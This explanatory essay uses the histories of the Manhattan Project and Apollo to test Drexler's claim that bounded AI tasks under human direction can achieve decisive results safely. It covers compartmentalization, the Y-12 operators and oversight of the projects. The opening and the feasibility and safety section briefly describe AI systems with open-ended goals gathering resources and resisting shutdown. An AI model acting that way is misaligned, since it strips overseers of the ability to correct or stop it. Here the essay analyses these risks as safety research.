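# The Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents for achieving decisive outcomes through limited AI tasks

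## What do the Manhattan Project and Apollo have to do with limited AI tasks?

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Project Apollo was the later NASA programme that landed astronauts on the Moon. Each involved hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom worked on only one small part. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the two projects as examples of what a government can do when it commits money and talent to a single goal. The projects also bear on the narrower question of how much of a large goal any one AI system would have to pursue for AI to matter strategically.

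The question comes from a worry about control. An AI system that pursues a large goal over a long time has reason to gather resources and to keep anyone from switching it off, because both help with almost any large goal. A system that does one bounded task, with a fixed scope, budget and end point, and then stops seems to have much less reason to do either. But bounded tasks look small. Translating a manual or sizing a pump does not change the balance between rival states, and a government that wanted to change it might decide that it needs the more dangerous kind of system.

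Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, thinks this choice is a false one. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he observes that in a large human undertaking nobody understands all of the work and no single mind directs it, "yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon". He would have AI systems work in a similar way, on bounded tasks within a structure that people direct. He makes the comparison in a single sentence and does not discuss the history behind it. It also fits Apollo better than the Manhattan Project, where most workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

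### The basic terms

Building a restaurant kitchen illustrates the terms. Suppose a cook wants to open a restaurant in a town that already has one and can support only one. The cook splits the job into plumbing, ventilation, a stone counter and so on, which is decomposition. The stonecutter gets a bounded task, which is to make one counter at an agreed size and price by the end of the month, and nothing more. The plumber and the stonecutter never need to meet if both work from the same drawing of the hole for the sink, with its measurements and the position of the drain. That hole is an interface, the agreed boundary where two separately made parts meet. If the counter turns out to block the gas valve, somebody who can see the whole kitchen has to decide which part to change. Joining the parts and resolving the conflicts between them is integration. If the new restaurant opens and the old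 one closes for good, the cook has a decisive outcome, a result that settles a contest or lastingly changes what others can do.

Compartmentalization is a further, optional step in which a project is divided so that people working on one part cannot learn what the other parts do. A cook who feared that word would reach the rival might tell the stonecutter only that a customer wants a counter. The stonecutter could still cut the same stone to the same drawing, but might have asked about the gas if told that the counter was for a kitchen.

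In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) breaks the bomb down in much the same way, using a diagram in which some boxes need all of their parts and others need only one of several alternatives. A working bomb required the basic physics, a major political commitment and the development of a weapon. The weapon could use uranium-235 or plutonium. A uranium bomb required separating the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, for which there were several candidate methods, and building a gun-like device to drive two pieces of it together. The Americans pursued both kinds of bomb, and they tried the separation methods in parallel to improve the odds that one would work.

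Ord points out that he could have kept subdividing indefinitely and had to judge where to stop. He also admits that the diagram leaves things out. For example, reactors are on the plutonium branch because they produce plutonium, but they also helped physicists understand uranium well enough to make the uranium bomb, which the diagram doesn't show. A manager who worked from the diagram alone could cut a branch without realizing that another depended on it. This is one reason integration takes more than a list of parts.

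### The size of the two programmes

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. The first test took place in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. A civilian commission took over in 1946. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) puts the cost by then at $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Ord counts spending only to August 1945, adds the cost of refitting the bombers and training their crews, and gets $1.83 billion. By his breakdown, Oak Ridge took 60% of the money, Hanford 20%,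 and Los Alamos, the part most people picture, 4%.

President Kennedy publicly set Apollo's goal on 25 May 1961, when he told Congress that the country should land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. At the time, the United States had made only one human spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. The first landing came on 20 July 1969 and the sixth and last in December 1972. NASA puts the programme's total cost at $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts it at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, because it counts $5.2 billion of ground facilities, salaries and overhead as well as direct costs.

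The Congressional Research Service set both programmes beside a third case, federal research on energy technology since the oil crisis of the 1970s:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average per year (2008 dollars) | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
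| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more in total than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and observers have generally judged it less successful. The Congressional Research Service emphasises the difference in goals. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back. Energy research had to serve diversity of supply, commercial viability and environmental protection together, and these sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the spacecraft, so neither had to succeed on the market. Both programmes had a goal that somebody could state in a sentence and check, so as precedents they are weaker evidence about goals that people cannot state so simply.

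NASA's *The First Step*, an account of its Langley research centre, says that Apollo employed 400,000 Americans at its peak and needed the support of over 20,000 industrial firms and universities. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives a slightly larger count for NASA's workforce at the height of the effort: 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's own centres and 10,000 in universities. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that the contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 people in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

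Counts for the Manhattan Project vary much more, from about 125,000 to over 600,000, mostly because of turnover. Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, cites the project's once-secret personnel history, which records 125,310 active employees at the peak in June 1944. That count includes contractors' staff but leaves out several thousand military personnel, as Ord notes, which helps to explain why other sources, such as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, put the peak at approximately 130,000. Construction at Hanford lost an average of 20% of its workers a month and construction at Oak Ridge 17%, and the contractors had to replace them. By the end of 1946 the project had made about 610,000 hires, though Wellerstein allows that some of these may have been the same people returning. He estimates that some 485,000 of the hires came before the end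 of the war, so "half a million people built the bomb" and "600,000 people worked on the project" are both defensible. The National Park Service gives well over 600,000 in *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* and more than 500,000 in *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*.

If a construction crew can finish a plant while losing a fifth of its workers every month, the knowledge it needs is presumably in the drawings, the schedules and the heads of a few supervisors. Most of the jobs must have been ones that a newcomer could learn quickly and leave without disrupting the work. Such jobs are about as close as human labour comes to an AI system that does its task and stops, though the comparison fits the construction sites far better than the laboratory at Los Alamos.

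Like Apollo, the Manhattan Project gave much of its work to outside firms. The Monsanto Chemical Company, for example, purified polonium in Dayton, Ohio, for the bombs' initiators, according to the Nuclear Museum.

### How decisive they were

The bomb was decisive by almost any definition. Japan surrendered a few days after the second attack, though the timing alone does not prove that the bomb caused the surrender. The effect on other governments is clear. Before Hiroshima, no state could be sure that such a weapon was feasible at a price it could afford. Ord writes that the Soviet Union scaled up its own programme immediately afterwards.

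Apollo was decisive only in the sense that it settled a declared contest. In April 1961 Kennedy asked whether there was a chance of beating the Soviets to the Moon, and he wanted a space programme "in which we could win". The political scientist W. Henry Lambright, in *Managing America to the Moon*, gives the programme's rationales as pride, prestige and Cold War competition. The United States won the race with the whole world watching, but this did not take away anything the Soviet Union could previously do. NASA's budget proposal in 1973 recorded that the programme had met its objectives and needed no more money. Apollo is therefore good evidence about dividing very hard engineering among many people, but weak evidence about changing the balance of power.

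### Hidden purpose and narrow expertise

Only officials and top scientists knew what the Manhattan Project was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. Bill Wilcox, who went to work at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and was told, "Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* reports that by the end of the war Oak Ridge had 75,000 inhabitants and Hanford had 50,000, yet neither town appeared on maps.

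Everyone on Apollo knew the goal was to reach the Moon. Boeing, North American and Douglas each built one stage of the rocket, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance system. A guidance engineer might know almost nothing about fuel pumps, but only because pumps were someone else's specialty. Lambright describes 400,000 people "held together by mutual dependencies and the lunar vision". Owen Morris, who managed the lunar module, recalled in NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999) that probably the biggest challenge was setting up communication so that everybody understood how the programme worked. On the Manhattan Project, an army security officer at Oak Ridge would have considered that a security breach.

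A specialist who knows the overall goal and a worker who has only a specification both have a limited view of the project, but they differ in what they can do when something is wrong. The specialist can see that a part will not serve the goal, or can refuse to work toward it. The worker can at most notice that the part departs from the specification. An AI system with a bounded task could be in either position, depending on what the people who assign the task choose to tell it.

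The usual debate about AI and these programmes is also about secrecy, but at the level of national policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* names the Manhattan Project and Apollo as the two salient analogies for a future in which the US government takes control of domestic AI development. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want any such effort to follow Apollo, because they expect a secret military project to destroy public trust and feed a race with China. The writers reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* disagree about whether secrecy works, partly because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Drexler's remark is about how the work is organized, which has to be settled separately from who should own a national AI programme and who may look inside it.

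### Feasibility and safety

Drexler argues that work divided into bounded tasks can reach a decisive result, and that dividing the work this way keeps it under control. The first claim, about feasibility, needs different evidence from the second, about safety.

The two programmes clearly support some version of the feasibility claim, since the bomb worked and the astronauts returned safely. But they do not show that such a result is possible when nobody has the overall goal in mind. Most of the workers had a limited view of the project, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, and the senior scientists knew exactly what they were building. More generally, Ord treats the bomb as a source of hints for later technologies and warns against using it as a map.

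Drexler supports the safety claim by arguing that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, so an AI system given such an assignment has no cause to seek power. Human history cannot test this argument directly, because Oak Ridge operators and Apollo engineers had lives and ambitions beyond their jobs. But it can show whether outsiders could understand, question and stop a project divided into separate tasks.

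Apollo was far more open to scrutiny by elected officials than the Manhattan Project was. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project or visiting its sites. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while they remained, by the account of Groves and others, "completely in the dark". The secrecy that kept workers from knowing the project's purpose also kept most of their elected representatives from knowing it. NASA, by contrast, had to justify Apollo's budget to Congress, and disputes within the programme could become public. In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, thought Apollo was falling behind and wanted more money for it. When the head of the agency, James Webb, refused, Holmes went to the press, and the dispute reached Kennedy, who backed Webb. Both programmes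 divided their work among hundreds of thousands of people, but only Apollo was open to this sort of challenge, so the division of work cannot explain the difference.

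## How could people build an atomic bomb without knowing what they were making?

Most people on the Manhattan Project could do their work without knowing about the bomb because somebody else had turned its requirements into instructions for each job. A pipefitter needed a drawing, and a machine operator needed to know where a needle should point. The Army made sure such workers learned little more than that by enforcing rules based on need-to-know, the principle that each person receives only the information their job requires.

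### The rules

The civilian committees that ran uranium research before 1942 already kept their research groups apart, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. The Army extended the practice to almost everything the project did. Its regulations allowed people to see classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and then only as much as their jobs required. Managers also had to organize employees into small teams, as far as possible, and forbid each team to inspect or discuss the others' work.

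The Army also split up the blueprints of the production plants and distributed the pieces so that no reader could learn much about the whole. It required commercial firms to make the equipment it ordered in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that no supplier could easily work out what the materials were for.

Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford were far apart, and nobody could travel between them without General Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Military police guarded the checkpoints at each site day and night. The FBI checked every worker's background, which often took several weeks. Virginia Coleman, a chemist at Oak Ridge, recalls in the museum's *Virginia Coleman’s Interview* that she waited in a "bullpen" until her clearance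 came through. Each worker then wore a badge showing a photograph, job position and clearance level. Construction workers, junior engineers and metallurgical workers generally had red or blue badges and learned only what they needed. White badges went to the leading physicists and engineers, who generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

Contact between laboratories required a written agreement. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, whose Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on the reactors that would make plutonium. They agreed that the two laboratories could share information if it would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and the channels they could use. It ruled out information about production reactors, military weapons and the timetable. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer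 or one designated group leader had to go to Chicago. Anyone who needed something the agreement left out had to ask Groves or the district engineer, the officer who ran the production sites. The agreement served as an interface between the laboratories, and the people who drew it up had to guess what each would need to know.

Code words protected the papers that did have to travel. Plutonium became 94, Los Alamos became Site Y, and Compton became A. H. Comas. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols’s Interview*, Nichols, who became district engineer in August 1943, recalls that no letters passed between Oak Ridge and Washington. Groves gave him approvals orally at meetings. As his authorization, Nichols kept a photographic copy of each report that President Roosevelt had approved, with certain figures cut out.

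Security officers at Los Alamos read all incoming and outgoing mail and removed anything about the site's location or its work. They questioned Richard Feynman, a young theoretical physicist, about the coded puzzles he liked to send his wife, and asked him to stop. Elsewhere, the project's censors read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips. In June 1943 the federal Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium, plutonium and thorium. Groves had feared that this might do more harm than good, presumably because every editor in the country would learn from the request that uranium mattered. Newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford could still print some local news about the sites, since complete silence would have drawn more attention.

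Groves kept the people who enforced these rules close to him. John Lansdale ran a counterintelligence group for the project from inside Army intelligence, but he reported to Groves. When the War Department decided to hand such work to its regional commands at the start of 1944, Groves moved the group into his own organization and Lansdale into his Washington office. The head of security at Oak Ridge officially reported to Nichols but also kept Groves informed personally. Eleven branch offices covered the country, and undercover agents took jobs in the plants or posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. These officers had to look across the compartments that everybody else had to stay inside, and much of what they learned went to Groves.

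### Groves's reasons

Groves wanted to prevent small leaks as well as large ones, and a worker who knew only one fragment of the project could not leak the rest. His memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), describes piecing together published fragments as a prime source of knowledge for any intelligence service. A place name or a dropped phrase might mean nothing by itself, but an enemy who collected enough of them could reconstruct the project.

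Groves's other reason for compartmentalization would have applied even without an enemy. He wrote afterwards that it "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting". It reminded everyone that the project existed to make a particular product, not to satisfy their curiosity or add to their scientific knowledge. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical components. On that view, physicists had no special claim to know about the rest of the project.

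Groves thought compartmentalization made the work more efficient, but many of the scientists thought it slowed them down. Neither side could measure the effect, because nobody ran the same project without it. The operators at Oak Ridge provide some evidence for Groves's view, and Los Alamos provides some for the scientists'.

### Who knew what

Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and generally did not know what their plant made. Construction workers knew their trade and saw buildings going up, while plant operators saw machines running and knew how to run one of them. Both groups were very large. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium electromagnetically, had 22,000 workers at its peak, according to recollections by Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge's Calutrons* (2007). The National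 Park Service counts 10,000 young women among the people who ran its machines.

Senior technical staff knew much more, but not everything. Robert Thornton was a physicist from the Berkeley laboratory of Ernest Lawrence, who led the development of the electromagnetic method. Thornton moved to Tennessee Eastman, the company that operated Y-12, and directed work on the plant's second stage. He knew that he was enriching uranium and that it went to Los Alamos, but he was "not supposed to know anything about the diffusion plant", he says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Thornton’s Interview*.

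The diffusion plant, another part of Oak Ridge, enriched uranium by a different method and sent its product to Thornton's machines. As more of that plant came into operation, the share of uranium-235 in its product rose from about 20% to 25% and higher. Every month or so, Thornton's group had to modify the pockets that collected the enriched uranium in their machines. To do this, they needed to know the concentration of the uranium they were receiving, but not how the diffusion plant had achieved it. Thornton admits that in practice he knew more than he was supposed to.

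Nichols supervised all the production of uranium-235 and plutonium. He says his job almost ended when those materials reached Los Alamos. He was not to give instructions there about matters such as the size of the bomb, but he could find out whatever he wanted by visiting, which he did about once every three months. The scientists at Los Alamos knew all about the weapon, but the agreement with Chicago restricted what they could learn about the production reactors.

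The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes Groves as the only person with knowledge of the entire project, although he also briefed a small committee above him. High office did not automatically entitle officials to the details. In *General Leslie Groves’s Interview Part 4*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves says that Harry Hopkins, one of Roosevelt's closest advisers, "knew what any outsider would know". Someone might have told Hopkins that Oak Ridge had an electromagnetic plant and a gas diffusion plant, but Groves doubted that he could have remembered the names.

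### An operator at Y-12

The machines at Y-12 were calutrons, which Lawrence's laboratory had developed from its particle accelerator, the cyclotron. Each one separated uranium-235, which is less than 1% of natural uranium, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. In Rockwell's account, electric heaters turned a uranium salt into vapour inside a D-shaped tank. The vapour rose past a filament that gave its atoms an electric charge, and a strong magnetic field made the charged atoms travel in a semicircle. The heavier atoms swung slightly wider and landed in one receiver, while the lighter ones landed in another just beside it. Many atoms scattered and the separation was far from complete, so the uranium went through two stages. The first, called Alpha, raised the share of uranium-235 to about 10 or 15%, by Thornton's recollection. The second, called Beta, raised it much further.

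According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, each Alpha installation held up to 96 tanks in an oval 122 feet long, which the staff called a racetrack. Y-12 eventually had five Alpha buildings and four Beta buildings. Every tank needed somebody to watch and adjust it. At Berkeley, only people with advanced degrees in physics or engineering had done this, and Nichols worried that the plant might need "hundreds or even thousands of PhDs". Tennessee Eastman, which was struggling to hire enough people of any kind, recruited young women straight out of high school.

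Operators first attended a training class. Gladys Owens, who appears in the foreground of the best-known photograph of the control room, recalled sixty years later that at the end of hers, a man clearly in authority told the class he could not say what they would be doing. "I can only tell you how to do it," he said, adding that if the enemy got it first, "God help us!" Her account appears in the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*.

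Robert Livingston, who had come from Berkeley to work for Tennessee Eastman, saw young women burst into tears when they walked into the plant, with its giant pumps, cranes and noise. Once they got used to it, he said, they could sit in front of a control panel and be "the most patient person in the world". The panels, known as cubicles, stood in rooms apart from the racetracks. An operator spent most of her shift in front of a set of meters and knobs.

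A calutron operator turned the knobs she had learned to turn until the meters showed the reading she had learned to expect. George Banic, who worked on the calutrons for years, described how engineers kept the correct reading the same when the uranium entering the machines became richer in uranium-235. They fitted the meters with shunts, which divert part of an electric current around a meter and so change what it shows. This made the job easier and also hid the uranium's purity, a sensitive fact that Banic said the operators didn't know and "didn't need to know".

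The plant's success was measured by the amount of enriched uranium in the receivers, but the operator's job was to keep a needle steady and tell her supervisor if she couldn't. As the process became more stable, one operator could look after two to four cubicles, according to Chris Keim, another early member of the Y-12 staff.

Some operators also received a false explanation. Nichols recalled that one cover story told Tennessee Eastman's employees they were making a gasoline catalyst to extend the range of bombers, and said there were several such stories. Rockwell remembered that the women had heard they were making some sort of catalyst. This went further than need-to-know, which only requires managers to withhold information that workers can do without. Owens knew that she hadn't been told what her work was for, but a colleague who believed the catalyst story had a plausible answer and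 less reason to keep asking. Any judgment that colleague made about whether to take part was based on a lie.

The National Park Service reports that several operators remembered coworkers who disappeared from their jobs without warning, often because they had been too curious.

### The contest with Lawrence's scientists

In Oak Ridge's most famous story about these operators, they outproduced the physicists who had designed their machines. The story comes from Nichols, whose recollections appear in the American Nuclear Society's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025). Nichols told Lawrence that the young women were producing more than Lawrence's PhDs. Lawrence thought he was crazy. They checked, and Nichols was right, but Lawrence said his men weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, and the women still produced more. Nichols thought they won because "they were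 trained like soldiers", while the scientists kept stopping to find the cause of even minor fluctuations in the dials.

The story rests on Nichols's word, and he had reasons to enjoy telling it, since he was responsible for the plant, had worried about how to staff it, and saw the cheaper solution vindicated. His grandniece co-wrote the article series that includes the story. His account doesn't give the contest's date, length or output figures. It also appears alongside remarks about Lawrence that Nichols made in 1965, in the second part of his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, so at least some of these memories were twenty years old when he recorded them.

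The two sides may not have had equal machines, either. Lawrence's team broke in each new unit and handed it to Tennessee Eastman once they had learned how to run it, so the operators may have been running units whose early faults the scientists had already found. Nichols does not say whether the contest corrected for this.

Later retellings add little. The U.S. Department of Energy repeats the result, and the Tennessee Encyclopedia places the losing team at Berkeley, which does not fit Nichols's description of Lawrence's people running units at Oak Ridge. Rockwell's testimony is more useful because it is a separate memory of similar behaviour. He recalled that a PhD would sometimes offer to improve the tuning but make it worse, and the operator would then have to undo the change.

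The operators probably ran a machine that was already running steadily at least as well as the scientists did, though the margin is unknown. The contest also favoured them because it measured output, so an hour spent tracing a fluctuation counted as a loss even if it led to a better machine the next month. A plant full of operators who never asked why would have done well in the contest, but somebody still had to redesign the collecting pockets whenever the incoming uranium changed.

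### Why the operators could work in ignorance

The operator had a local, measurable target. She could see at once whether the needle was in the right place, and she could put it there without knowing about the war, the bomb or even uranium. If her instructions had been to "help produce a weapon as fast as possible", she would have needed to know nearly everything about the project.

In March 1943, well before the main plant was ready, Y-12 finished a small building with a few working calutrons and used it to develop the equipment and give people practical training. Lawrence's laboratory eventually sent about 200 of its staff to Oak Ridge. They worked out how to run each new unit before an operator sat down at it, so she received a procedure that somebody had already tested.

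Supervisors knew more than the operators and could call on people who knew more still. This took little of their time because usually nothing was wrong. Livingston said the operators ran the process with "rather a small amount of supervision".

Above all, people who understood the process had designed it. Before moving to Oak Ridge, Thornton spent time in Boston with the engineering firm Stone & Webster, answering its engineers' daily questions as they turned laboratory drawings into industrial equipment. Physicists and engineers had decided what each knob should do and which readings were normal before the operators started work.

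If an engineer had fitted the wrong shunt, an operator would have carefully held the needle in the wrong place without knowing it. Y-12 shows that workers with very little context can produce a strategic material on an industrial scale, but it depended on other people having enough context to choose the readings those workers maintained.

### The Los Alamos colloquium

Nobody at Los Alamos could write such a procedure for designing the bomb, because nobody had designed one yet. Oppenheimer therefore held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem. Anyone with a white badge could attend. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Los Alamos veteran Ben Diven recalls that the colloquium was open to every staff member and that he thought hundreds came. He says Oppenheimer insisted that they be free to discuss everything.

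The leader of a group would usually describe its work, progress and difficulties. Haskell Sheinberg, another veteran, remembered that speakers always ended by listing their major problems and asking who could help. Diven said that very often somebody with no connection to the group would have an idea that turned out to be important. Sheinberg thought that a person from another discipline might see a different cause for a problem, and sometimes trace it to the properties of the group's starting materials.

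That kind of help is hard to arrange under need-to-know, because someone has to decide in advance what each person needs to be told. In these cases, neither the speaker nor the listener knew beforehand that the listener could help. The physicists who tried to use graphite in the first reactors had a similar problem, and their work was in trouble until chemists pointed to boron and other impurities in the graphite. The German project also had trouble with graphite, and the historian Alex Wellerstein says that its physicists did not work with chemists and industry in the way the Americans did.

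David Kaiser, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that Oppenheimer set up the colloquium over the objections of Groves and other military leaders. Some of them, he says, wanted to keep the laboratory's divisions apart so that no one person could learn too much about the project as a whole. A weekly colloquium for hundreds of people defeated that purpose. Kaiser says that the two sides "eventually came to work it out", but does not give Groves's reasons for accepting the colloquium.

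Groves's other decisions suggest two reasons. The first is that he put the bomb ahead of security. He said that every security decision had to follow from the need to complete the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". He had already cleared Oppenheimer, despite Oppenheimer's past associations with Communists, because he considered him essential. If Oppenheimer, as the laboratory's director, insisted that it could not solve its problems without open discussion, Groves had a strong reason to give way.

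The openness also stopped at the edge of the site. The people at the colloquium lived on an isolated mesa behind guarded fences, and security officers read their mail. They could talk freely to each other but were cut off from almost everyone else, although this did not keep out Soviet spies. Groves could also have justified the colloquium under his own rule, which let people know whatever their jobs required. Y-12 operators only needed to know about a few knobs and a reading, but nobody could predict everything that people at Los Alamos would need to know.

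## Who joined the pieces of the Manhattan Project, and who supervised them?

The operators at Y-12 and the scientists at Los Alamos depended on decisions they had no part in: which uranium plants to build, what each should send to the next, and how to change course when a discovery in one place made work in another useless. General Groves made most of these decisions. A small committee supervised him, two senior scientists advised him, and Oppenheimer's laboratory told him what the bomb needed. Hardly anyone outside this group knew enough to question what it did.

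### Groves and the committees

In the summer of 1942 no one was responsible for joining the parts of the project. The Army had just taken over construction from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime science agency run by the engineer Vannevar Bush, while a committee of scientists known as S-1 still managed the research. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's history of the project, the Army and the committee had no way to settle disagreements. The scientists wanted to buy a production site in Tennessee immediately, but Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, delayed the purchase to study the site further. The Army appointed Groves on 17 September, and within two days he had moved to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for the project's materials.

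Bush and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, then set up the Military Policy Committee to oversee Groves. Bush represented the scientists, Rear Admiral William Purnell the Navy and General Wilhelm Styer the Army. Officials had proposed a committee of seven or nine. According to *Book Summaries*, a digest of Groves's memoir, Groves argued for three because he could keep three people informed and get their advice readily. Above the committee, a Top Policy Group with direct access to the president kept authority over broad policy.

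James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was Bush's alternate on the committee and followed the science closely for him. Richard Tolman, dean of the graduate school at the California Institute of Technology, was Groves's special adviser, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Both men could visit the laboratories, understand a technical argument and report their findings to people who could act on them.

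The first large decision under this arrangement was which ways of making bomb material to pursue. Four were still in contention in the autumn of 1942, each backed by a laboratory that wanted its own method chosen. On 12 November the Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge because its parts kept failing, and moved the other three to full-scale construction without pilot plants. Groves then asked Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a last review. After two weeks of travelling between the laboratories, Lewis's group ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant, despite an impassioned presentation by Lawrence.

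Conant disagreed with the review because a gaseous diffusion plant could not deliver any enriched uranium until all of it was running, whereas electromagnetic machines might produce enough for a bomb in 1944. Conant and the reviewers reached a compromise, and Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. Lawrence knew more than any of them about his electromagnetic machines, but he could not fairly compare the machines with a rival method that he had not built and had strong reason to doubt.

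The project's leaders did not always know what was happening below them either. That November the S-1 committee discovered that Arthur Compton was building the first experimental reactor under a sports stadium in Chicago. He had not told the committee or Groves. Groves and a group of scientists took several days to conclude that the experiment posed little danger to the city.

### Three uranium plants in series

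By 1944 the project was building two uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and both were in trouble. Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, was producing less than its designers had hoped. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, was designed to pump a uranium gas through thousands of barriers with microscopic holes, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more often than heavier ones. Its engineers still had no barrier that worked well enough.

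The eventual solution involved a third method, liquid thermal diffusion, which the project had passed over more than once. A uranium compound fills the narrow gap between a hot inner pipe and a cooled outer pipe. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 tend to collect near the hot wall and rise, so the material at the top becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The equipment was simple, with almost no moving parts, but it used an enormous amount of steam and could not practically enrich uranium to bomb grade.

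Philip Abelson, a young American physicist, began experimenting with the method in 1940. The K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* reports that the government's uranium committee chose not to pursue it that year and that Bush also decided against it in 1942. By then Abelson was working for the Naval Research Laboratory, and the same account says the Navy connection brought "administrative and security complications". Roosevelt had instructed that the bomb should be an Army programme and the Navy kept out. The Naval Submarine League describes the Navy's uranium research as isolated from the Army's and in competition with it.

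Groves visited Abelson's pilot plant in September 1942, just before he formally took charge of the project, and left thinking that the Navy was not working urgently enough. He went back in December with Lewis, who recommended that the work continue. Popular versions of the story can wrongly give the impression that Groves had never heard of Abelson.

The two sides told each other very little. In January 1943 Abelson's superior, Ross Gunn, asked Bush for information about reactors because the Navy hoped to use them to power submarines. Bush refused. Gunn did not know that the Chicago reactor had run six weeks earlier.

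Scientists from the S-1 committee visited Abelson's plant soon afterwards and calculated that making bomb-grade uranium by thermal diffusion alone would take 21,800 columns, each 36 feet tall, which would have to run for 600 days before the plant reached full production. The committee put the cost at about $75 million and expected no enriched uranium before 1946. One of the visitors, Eger Murphree, suggested using thermal diffusion only for the first part of the enrichment, in place of the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant, but the committee decided against it.

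The project eventually did something close to what Murphree had suggested, so its leaders had the essential idea more than a year before they used it. In early 1943, though, they still expected the two big plants to work on time, and they had no routine for reviewing Abelson's work again if that expectation changed. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, a US government history, describes Groves as "not up-to-date" on the Navy's progress by the spring of 1944.

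News of Abelson's results reached Los Alamos through William Parsons, a Navy captain who led the ordnance work there. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls being told to take a summary of the results to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight o'clock one evening, where Parsons met him. In March 1944 Oppenheimer asked Conant for the Navy's reports, and in late April he wrote to Groves.

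Oppenheimer proposed using Abelson's columns to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it to Y-12. A calutron could process only so many atoms a day, so if the incoming uranium contained twice as much uranium-235, the machine could collect roughly twice as much in the same time. Oppenheimer thought this would raise Y-12's output by 30 or 40%, many months before K-25 was due to start.

Groves sent Murphree, Lewis and Tolman to inspect Abelson's new plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. They thought Oppenheimer was basically right but too optimistic about the numbers, and said enlarging the Philadelphia plant would not provide enough material. They recommended a full-scale plant at Oak Ridge, which could use steam from the power station already being built for K-25. Groves approved it on 24 June 1944. His advisers expected construction to take six months, but he gave the contractor four. To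 save time, the builders copied Abelson's rack of 102 columns twenty-one times.

The rush led to a fatal accident in September 1944, when a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded in Philadelphia and killed two men who were training to run the new plant. Investigators blamed the use of nickel-lined steel cylinders. Seamless nickel would have been safer, but the Army had claimed the nickel supply for its own needs.

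The new plant, called S-50, had all its columns running by March 1945. From that spring the three plants worked in sequence:

| Plant | Method | Uranium-235 going in | Uranium-235 coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | 0.71% | 0.89% |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | 0.89% | About 23% |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic | About 23% | About 89% |

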